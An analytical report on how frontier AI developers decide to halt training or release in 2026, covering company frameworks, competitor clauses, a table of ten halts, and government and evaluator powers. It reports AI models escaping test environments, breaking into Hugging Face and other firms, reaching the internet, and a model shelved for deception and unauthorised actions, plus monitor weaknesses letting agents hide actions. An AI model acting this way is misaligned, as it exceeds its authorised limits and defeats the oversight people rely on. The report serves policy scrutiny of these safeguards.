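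Anthropic's policy now requires it to publish a risk report every three to six months, explain why the benefits of continuing justify the risks, and grade itself against a public list of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments". If its case for continuing relies heavily on the danger that other developers pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, can approve it themselves.

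Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February, and none of the revisions restored the promise to pause. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still in use in mid-November, when Zinner (2026) examined it in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

### A threshold met by forecast

The threshold for automated AI research matters most in Anthropic's policy because both duties to delay depend on it. Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress, automation is a plausible cause of much of that doubling, and the trend seems likely to speed up further.

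Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the compute and methods three times as efficient, together equivalent to nine times the compute. Two such years are equivalent to 81 times the compute (9 × 9), so the threshold is an 81-fold increase in one year. Reaching it takes much more than doubling researchers' speed, because chip supply and other factors also limit progress. Anthropic redefined the threshold in April and again in July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

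In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted report and, according to Zinner, calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the ninefold example, a factor of 1.97 would give a 76-fold increase instead of an 81-fold one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

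On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The next day it told the US securities regulator that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible, but they leave unclear whether the duties to delay apply, because those duties cover a highly capable model that Anthropic has or will "imminently develop". Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

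Some of Anthropic's obligations apply whatever its rivals do. It must carry out ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search those logs for threats. It must also test its models' alignment systematically and publish the findings with outside review. Anthropic can fulfil all of these substantial duties while it trains its next model.

### What "High" and "Critical" require at OpenAI

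OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) allowed further development only of models whose risk after safeguards was High or lower. The 2025 version rates a model's capabilities before safeguards are applied. A model rated High could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and one rated Critical could open new routes. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

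OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to protect a model rated High against theft and not to deploy it until OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, but training can continue. For a model rated Critical, OpenAI must also reduce the risks during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. The 2025 text did not specify which safeguards would be enough at the Critical level, and it required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified them.

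That is a real stopping rule, but its condition for resuming is weak because the company that wants to resume also writes the standard it has to meet. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, says it is very unclear what level of assurance would be enough even for a High model. It also calls the Critical threshold for hacking extremely high.

OpenAI's threshold for AI research is also high. Its Critical level requires either a superhuman AI researcher or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A threefold acceleration would be well past Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's, although the two companies measure from different baselines. OpenAI can also remove a danger from its list, as it did in 2025 with persuasion, which previously had its own Critical level. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness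 Framework 2.0*, found the reasons for that change unconvincing.

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its coming model Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Eleven days later it said it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the rewrite to models approaching or reaching thresholds that OpenAI had mostly imagined in 2023. OpenAI also made closer monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which uses about 20 per cent more compute, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

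OpenAI had to write the Critical safeguards because the old text left them blank, but it was now doing so while a valuable model was on hold. A new version would be an improvement if it specified what evidence allows work to resume and let someone who doesn't run the training programme judge whether that evidence exists.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's framework mainly governs deployment. When a model reaches a critical capability level, staff prepare a safety case, and an internal body must accept it before release. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the same requirement applies to large-scale use inside the company. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), came out on 17 April. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent assessment, welcomes the framework's tougher security standard but calls the new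 section on governance thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) requires the company to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta can't reduce the risk. If Corvane's model already enables the same scenario, Meta's model doesn't uniquely enable it. The word "uniquely" therefore has much of the effect of an explicit competitor clause.

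xAI, now part of SpaceX, set numerical limits in its *Risk Management Framework* (2025). One is that a model must lie in fewer than half the cases on a test called MASK before deployment. Outsiders can understand and check a number like that more easily than a phrase such as "sufficiently minimized". It is also a lenient number, and it governs deployment, so xAI could keep training a model that failed.

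### How competitor clauses change the criterion

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). It must first confirm the facts rigorously, judge that lowering them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

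Under such a clause, a developer must consider what rivals have done in addition to comparing its model with a written threshold. Its rules can therefore require a halt in March and none in April for the same model with the same test results, even though the model has become no safer.

OpenAI's version sets a lower limit, since the company must stay stricter than the rival it is responding to, but that limit moves with the least careful developer. Suppose Corvane sells a model with a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and Larkfield's safeguards keep its model's chance at 1 per cent. If Larkfield relaxes them until the chance is 5 per cent, its model is still only half as likely to cause a disaster as Corvane's. But the combined chance of disaster, if the two are independent, rises from 10.9 per cent to 14.5. Under OpenAI's conditions that increase should probably rule out the change,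 but OpenAI would decide whether it was "meaningful".

The best argument for competitor clauses comes from Anthropic, which says that a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to less careful companies. If Larkfield stops just short of a dangerous ability and Corvane reaches it two months later, the public faces the danger anyway, and Larkfield has less money and less influence over regulation. Amodei adds that a leading company can pull others towards better practices because they compete with it for staff and customers. He also argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz replies that a company racing to lead also pushes the others to race, and that it could set a good example from second place.

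The argument for the clauses is strong when a careless rival is close behind and its model would create the same danger, and weaker when the rival is a year away. Every developer can also use it as an excuse not to stop. Each of five companies can be right that stopping alone would achieve little, even if stopping together would achieve a great deal. Anthropic draws a similar conclusion in its policy, writing that it would probably be best for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers.

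### Who can overrule the decision

At Anthropic, the board can overrule the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. A risk report that relies heavily on what rivals are doing needs the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the board only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy itself. The board could therefore remove the approval requirement over the trustees' objections, and the trustees' remedy would be to replace directors.

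OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision after advice from the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff. The board can reverse it, and the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can separately hold back a release. Google DeepMind's managers answer to Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta in the same way, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX. At these three companies, directors who wanted to enforce their company's framework against a controlling founder could lose their seats.

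Outside reviewers can criticise but can't order a halt. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a risk report covers highly capable models and redacts so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. The Trust approves the reviewers and can request further reviews. Reviewers may publish their disagreements, but not confidential information. METR could state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, although METR was meant to spare them from relying on Anthropic's.

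Laws in California and the European Union now give some published safety commitments legal force, and developers have written separate documents to comply with these laws. When OpenAI announced its Frontier Governance Framework (2026), it said its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reports that Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, complains that this framework contains no binding provisions on internal use of models. A regulator or employee should therefore check which document contains a promise before relying on it.

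Anthropic's listing created another outside check. The company disclosed in an amendment to its prospectus that it had met the research threshold, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. Investors can sue over a materially false statement in a prospectus, which gives Anthropic a strong reason to report its thresholds accurately. But such a suit would be over investors' financial losses, and a court could award damages without stopping any training runs.

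## What happened when developers stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly halted or delayed work on their models in 2026. In each of the ten cases in the table, the company itself chose to stop and kept control over when to resume.

| When | What stopped | What continued | Stated reason | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic's general release of Mythos | Sale of older models | Safety | Four months | Anthropic's judgement |
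| July | OpenAI's use of frontier models with code or internet tools in research | Work without those tools | Break-in at Hugging Face | Varied by project | New controls on each project |
| Summer, announced 18 August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models for release | Smaller training runs, other research, customer products | The break-in, and Astra's possible hacking ability | Two weeks | Safer research systems and wider monitoring |
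| Until 28 August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests | Too little evidence of alignment | Longer than the two-week pause | More evidence of alignment |
| From 7 August | OpenAI's work on Astra that fell short of new security standards | Astra work that met them | Possible Critical hacking ability | Varied by project | Meeting the standards |
| Summer, announced 31 August | Anthropic's riskier training environments and outside hacking tests | Other training | Security and alignment | Several weeks for the environments | Anthropic's judgement |
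| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI's training, testing and internal tool use with its most capable models | Customer products | A model in training reached the internet | 11 days | Repairs after simulated escapes |
| 28 September | OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sale of GPT-6 Astra | Deception and unauthorised actions | Open-ended | Meeting OpenAI's standard for release |
| November to January | Anthropic's pretraining of its next model | Smaller research projects, customer products | Protection against theft, and alignment | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |
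| Announced 30 November | Anthropic's general release of some frontier models | Sale of existing models | Weak detection of misuse | Open-ended | Better detection |

None of these halts stopped all of a company's work on making its models more capable. OpenAI continued smaller training runs during the August measures (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) said of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping". The longest halt with a known end was the four-month hold on Mythos, which applied only to its release. OpenAI's two broad training pauses lasted 25 days in total.

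### The incidents behind the halts

In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then checked 141,000 of its own test runs and announced on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to work offline during training got onto the internet and used a public chatbot.

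No such incident prompted Anthropic to delay its next pretraining run. Amodei called the delay proactive, and the Associated Press quotes him as wanting "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

### Written rules and managers' judgement

A written rule had its clearest effect on 7 August, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. The company said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI did not wait for proof that Astra had crossed the threshold, a cautious approach that other developers could copy.

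The framework's 2025 text required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI wrote stricter security requirements and paused the Astra work that did not meet them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days after the trigger, reported that some Astra training already met the new requirements, while "a significant number of workloads" remained on hold. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment projects to the more secure systems first. AFP reported that the company began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September. The rule stopped some work, but OpenAI decided during the halt how much to stop and for how long.

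OpenAI probably paused reinforcement learning for two weeks more because of the break-in than because of its finding about Astra. Altman said by 30 July that the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If he meant the same pause, it began before OpenAI announced the finding. OpenAI's August post cites both events as reasons and gives the length of the pause but not its dates, so outsiders can't settle the order of events. OpenAI kept its largest run on hold after the two weeks and restarted it on 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026).

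OpenAI also adopted a much narrower stopping rule in August. Automated monitors watch a model's activity during training and tests, and if they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. Those teams then have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In early September, Fortune (2026) described the arrangement as an automatic pause.

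The September escape tested this rule within weeks. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The monitoring worked, but if this was a highest-priority alert, staff took roughly five times as long to stop the run as the rule allowed. Outsiders can identify the delay only because OpenAI had published a specific time limit, rather than a promise to pause "promptly", and later published the times of the alert and the shutdown.

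After stopping that one run, OpenAI paused all training, testing and tool use with its most capable models. The 30-minute rule covers only the activity that raised the alert, so managers decided on the wider halt.

OpenAI's managers also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised tasks and reporting what it had done (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model gave up less easily on hard tasks than its predecessor but was also more likely to continue without permission. Jain was describing bad behaviour rather than the dangerous abilities covered by the capability thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

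The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* relays the Wall Street Journal's judgement that major developers rarely shelve a model on safety grounds. Jain told the Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the report did not identify. Without the names of the tests, the scores and the pass mark, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how far the model fell short or whether a later one has improved enough.

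At Anthropic, no published rule forced the halts. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Amodei cited the four-month hold on Mythos while defending the company's record, which presents the hold as a choice. On 19 August, Axios reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. If those weeks came before the post, Anthropic had already paused some of its training when Axios published its report.

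Anthropic had reason to be confident in some of its precautions. Since April, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work. It had also built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person, and had cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters. But it reported a pause less than two weeks after it had considered its safeguards adequate, which gives outsiders little basis for predicting when it will stop.

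### How the companies decide to restart

OpenAI's condition for ending the September pause was more concrete than most. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, to find weaknesses before a model in training did. The agents escaped their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The company found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

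Under that finding, routes could still exist that are hard to exploit or that the monitors would catch. This may be a reasonable standard, since no computer system is free of flaws, but it relies on people acting quickly when a monitor alerts them, and in September they did not. OpenAI said it had improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before it resumed.

OpenAI designed the test, ran it and judged the results. It announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after training had resumed. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found during a pilot review earlier in the year. One of these could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it used, but they had not verified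 this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic's condition for restarting is vaguer. Amodei wrote that the delay could last longer if Anthropic was "not satisfied" with its safety and security work by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*), but he did not specify a test or score. The provisional date makes restarting in January the expected outcome, so anyone at Anthropic who wants more time will have to argue for an extension.

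The accompanying hold on general releases has a clearer purpose, but the test for ending it is no clearer. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the hold applies to some frontier models and will last until Anthropic is better at detecting and preventing misuse. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic separately limited internal use of one model while testing continued. This limit deserves more attention than it received, because it restricts what researchers can do with an unreleased model.

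Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day waiting period, which Amodei calls an experiment. He describes the company's measures as "first steps" that it hopes to formalise over time. That description is fair, because Anthropic can change or drop any of the measures without breaking a written commitment. They are evidence of what its managers wanted in November, but they don't indicate what the managers will have to do next year.

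### What stopping cost

OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models internally and externally, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He regards six weeks as substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said that Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back.

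These claims are plausible, but the cost of a delay depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose Larkfield's Heron 5 would have led the market for four months before Corvane matched it, earning an extra $2 billion a month over that period. A six-week delay would shorten the lead to about 2.6 months and cost Larkfield roughly $2.8 billion. But if Heron 5's new data centre was going to open six weeks late anyway, Larkfield could announce the same delay and lose nothing.

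Anthropic's delay may contain some of each. Mathur reports that the company has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, to make theft harder. If Anthropic insists on training its next model in such a cluster, the run has to wait until the cluster is ready. Choosing the higher standard is still a safety decision with a real downside for the company, but the length of the delay depends partly on construction and engineering.

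Anthropic probably lost less in immediate sales from the hold on Mythos than one might expect from four months without a new product. It was already short of chips to serve its customers, so it could use those chips to sell access to older models. But it gave up the higher prices and new customers that a much better model might have brought.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra may have cost it money sooner. The model was nearly ready for sale, so OpenAI had already paid for most of its development, and Google released several competing models around the time Astra would have launched. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a republished article and therefore a weak source, counts four Gemini 4 models from mid-October to 18 November. It also repeats Google's claim that the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents.

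Google had safety problems too. In September, after an enquiry from the Wall Street Journal, it disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies during a hacking test in May. The same month Logan Kilpatrick, who works at Google, said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google must have begun training its autumn models well before November, so their release does not show that it took advantage of Anthropic's delay. If the delay lets Google pull ahead, the models that both companies release in 2027 will show it.

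In September, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had postponed the launch of its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta had disclosed in August that a Muse model broke into another company during a misconfigured test. Zuckerberg mentioned the delay while implying that the industry didn't need to slow down. On that view, each company can decide for itself whether to delay, and its past delays become an argument against a common rule.

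Buying by index funds may also explain part of the rise in Anthropic's share price on 30 November. Tech Trenches, a technology blog, points out that the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares regardless of Amodei's essay.

### Whether Anthropic's delay was real

The blog Tech Trenches makes the fullest case for doubting the delay. It argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Anthropic is the only source for both the plan and the change, and it alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough. Meanwhile it kept selling new products, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei first called for a slower pace, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

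The product launches are the weaker part of this case. Anthropic announced its hold on general releases three weeks after the last launch, so the launches did not break it, and delaying a future model does not take current ones off sale. The launches do show that Anthropic gave up little this autumn, because a company that has just released two models can wait six weeks for its next training run more easily than one whose best model is a year old.

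The blog also calls it suspicious that Anthropic's warnings often come close to product launches and fundraising, though it admits that it can't prove anyone timed them. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic had so many of these events this autumn. It launched models on 22 September and 9 November, filed its prospectus on 26 October and listed its shares on 19 November. Every day from 22 September to the end of November was within 17 days of at least one of these events.

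The prospectus is the best evidence against the charge that Anthropic invented the delay. In it, the company told prospective investors that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect the model from theft. Tech Trenches itself believes that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The disclosure also came five weeks before the essay, in a list of risks that might put buyers off.

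But the legal risk comes from the wording of the prospectus, which is vague. It gives neither the original date nor a new one, so it would be true of a five-week delay or a ten-week one. An investor could sue if there had been no delay, but would struggle to show that pretraining was never going to begin in November. The prospectus also does not commit Anthropic to extending the delay in January if the work is unfinished.

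Outside evaluators could settle more of the dispute. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, a period that includes the filing of the prospectus and may include the decision to delay. Its task was to measure how quickly Anthropic's models were improving and did not include auditing the training schedule. It estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. An evaluator with similar access could compare the October schedule with the run's actual start date and report whether they match, without revealing anything about the model.

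Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz welcomes the access developers are giving, but says it falls short of the employee-like access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. Training schedules are also commercially sensitive, since rivals would like to know when Anthropic's next model will arrive. But confirming a past date would reveal much less than disclosing a future one, so secrecy is a poor reason to refuse that check once the run has started.

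## Who outside the company can order a halt

In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models, and Anthropic needed the government's permission to restore them. Most other outside bodies with a say over frontier AI can only ask for information, publish criticism or seek fines, so the company decides whether to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic also chose when to end every halt they began in 2026.

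| Body | What it can stop | On what finding | How fast | Has it done so? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Foreigners' access to a model, including a developer's own foreign staff | A national security risk | Within hours | Yes, in June 2026 |
| European Commission | Sale in the EU, with disputed reach over internal use | That a restriction is "necessary and appropriate" | No set deadline | No known case |
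| California's attorney general | Nothing directly, but can sue for fines | A breach of SB 53, or of the developer's own framework | At the pace of a lawsuit | No known case |
| New York's attorney general | Nothing directly, but can sue for fines | A breach of the RAISE Act | From January 2027 | No |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | Nothing | | | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing | | | No |
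| Courts | Any activity, if someone has a legal claim against it | Usually likely and irreparable harm | Days to years | No known order against a frontier training run |

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its then most powerful model, Mythos 5, with extra safeguards for public use, on 9 June 2026. Three days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to both models, requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either one. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the order, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

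Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. That night it switched both models off for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

The government said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards. CNN identified the partner as Amazon, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was but complied. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations two weeks later, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The suspension lasted 18 days.

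The episode shows that a government can use existing powers to take a frontier model off the market within hours, but that such an order does little to slow capability scaling. The order restricted who could use two finished models. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access too, which could slow research at a developer with many foreign staff. But the order contained nothing about training, and Anthropic finished training another model in July, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. That run was probably already under way while Fable was offline.

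The order was fast and had authority behind it, but it was a weak stopping rule in most other respects. There was no published threshold for how serious a flaw had to be to justify an order. Lutnick wrote in the letter lifting the controls that officials had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented", meaning the risk that the models would reach people who shouldn't have them, but neither side explained what had changed technically. Other developers could not have learned from the case how to avoid an order or get one lifted.

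The government also asked OpenAI, without issuing an order, to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners. OpenAI agreed but warned that this "should not become the long-term default". Altman said he didn't mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". A request like this is even harder for outsiders to judge than the Fable order, because there may be no document to challenge.

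### What European law allows

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission the clearest standing power to take a model off the market. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, a category that includes the main frontier models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and those experts can ask for access to the source code. Article 93 lets it request that a developer reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

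A developer that refuses such a request faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Larkfield's turnover were $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with the $20 billion it expected to earn from Heron 5. Larkfield could also stop selling in Europe and continue selling elsewhere.

The Act sets no deadline for any of this. The Commission may begin with a "structured dialogue", and it must hear the developer before imposing a fine, so it is unlikely to act as quickly as the Commerce Department.

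The EU AI Act's reach over training is doubtful. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks that stem from development as well as from use. If a developer sold Heron 4 in Europe while using an unreleased Heron 5 to build Heron 6, it would be unclear which article applied, and the Commission would probably have to convince a court that the Act covered that work.

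### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mostly a transparency law and gives no official the power to stop a model. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger) and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

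SB 53 prohibits developers from violating their own published frameworks. If Larkfield committed in its framework to halt training at three test networks out of ten, California could fine it for continuing. But Larkfield decides whether to make that commitment, and a $1 million fine is small compared with the cost of stopping. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and allowed the attorney general to seek an injunction, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

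New York similarly weakened its law. In June 2025, its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments replaced that ban with duties close to California's, though developers must report incidents faster, within 72 hours. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

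Senator Jerry McNerney introduced another Californian bill, SB 813, in 2025. Private organisations approved by the attorney general would certify AI models, and a certificate would help the developer defend itself against some injury claims. Revoking a certificate would expose the developer to more lawsuits but would not take the model off the market. Illinois' SB 315, like any other state bill, allows an outside halt only if it gives an official or a court the power to order one, and duties to publish, report or undergo an audit don't provide that power.

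### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The Accord is voluntary, so an auditor who objected to a training run would have to persuade the company to stop it.

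A public promise to halt can still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, and it has made companies destroy models. In 2021 it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete facial recognition algorithms developed with users' photos, after alleging that the company had misled those users. A developer that promised to halt but secretly continued might face a similar case, though probably long after the training run had finished.

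### Outsiders with desks inside

Outside testers used to see a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. The break-in at Hugging Face happened much earlier in development, and a misaligned model could interfere with its own successor while still inside the company. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and testing the finished model reveals little about those procedures.

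On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Three weeks later both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people cited in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. Anthropic said this was not true of all its talks. It said evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

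Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody who has other significant business with a developer should do this job. Accenture may do it well, but it has more to lose from a critical report than a nonprofit would.

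### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's 11 weeks of work at Anthropic show what deep access can reveal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says the project began before the September promise and is separate from it. METR had earlier tested Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents. In March, METR (2026) reported several new vulnerabilities, none of which severely undermined the company's main safety claims.

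This time METR had access to test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and interviews with staff. On Anthropic's index of benchmark results, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that a recent Anthropic document had put the figure at 1.7, and that METR's was higher because it included unreleased models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

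METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Someone who had read only that report could not have discovered this.

The estimate has weaknesses. Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate progress, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

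McCandlish defended Anthropic's heavy redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed in full. He said explaining the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That's a fair worry, and perhaps the hardest one for anyone who wants public evidence about recursive self-improvement. But McCandlish is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who decide whether the company's policy requires a delay.

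According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR had no power to impose a delay. Its work may have influenced Anthropic's disclosure to the securities regulator five days later, although Anthropic was already preparing its own analysis.

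### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the terms. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities there. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would detect it. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

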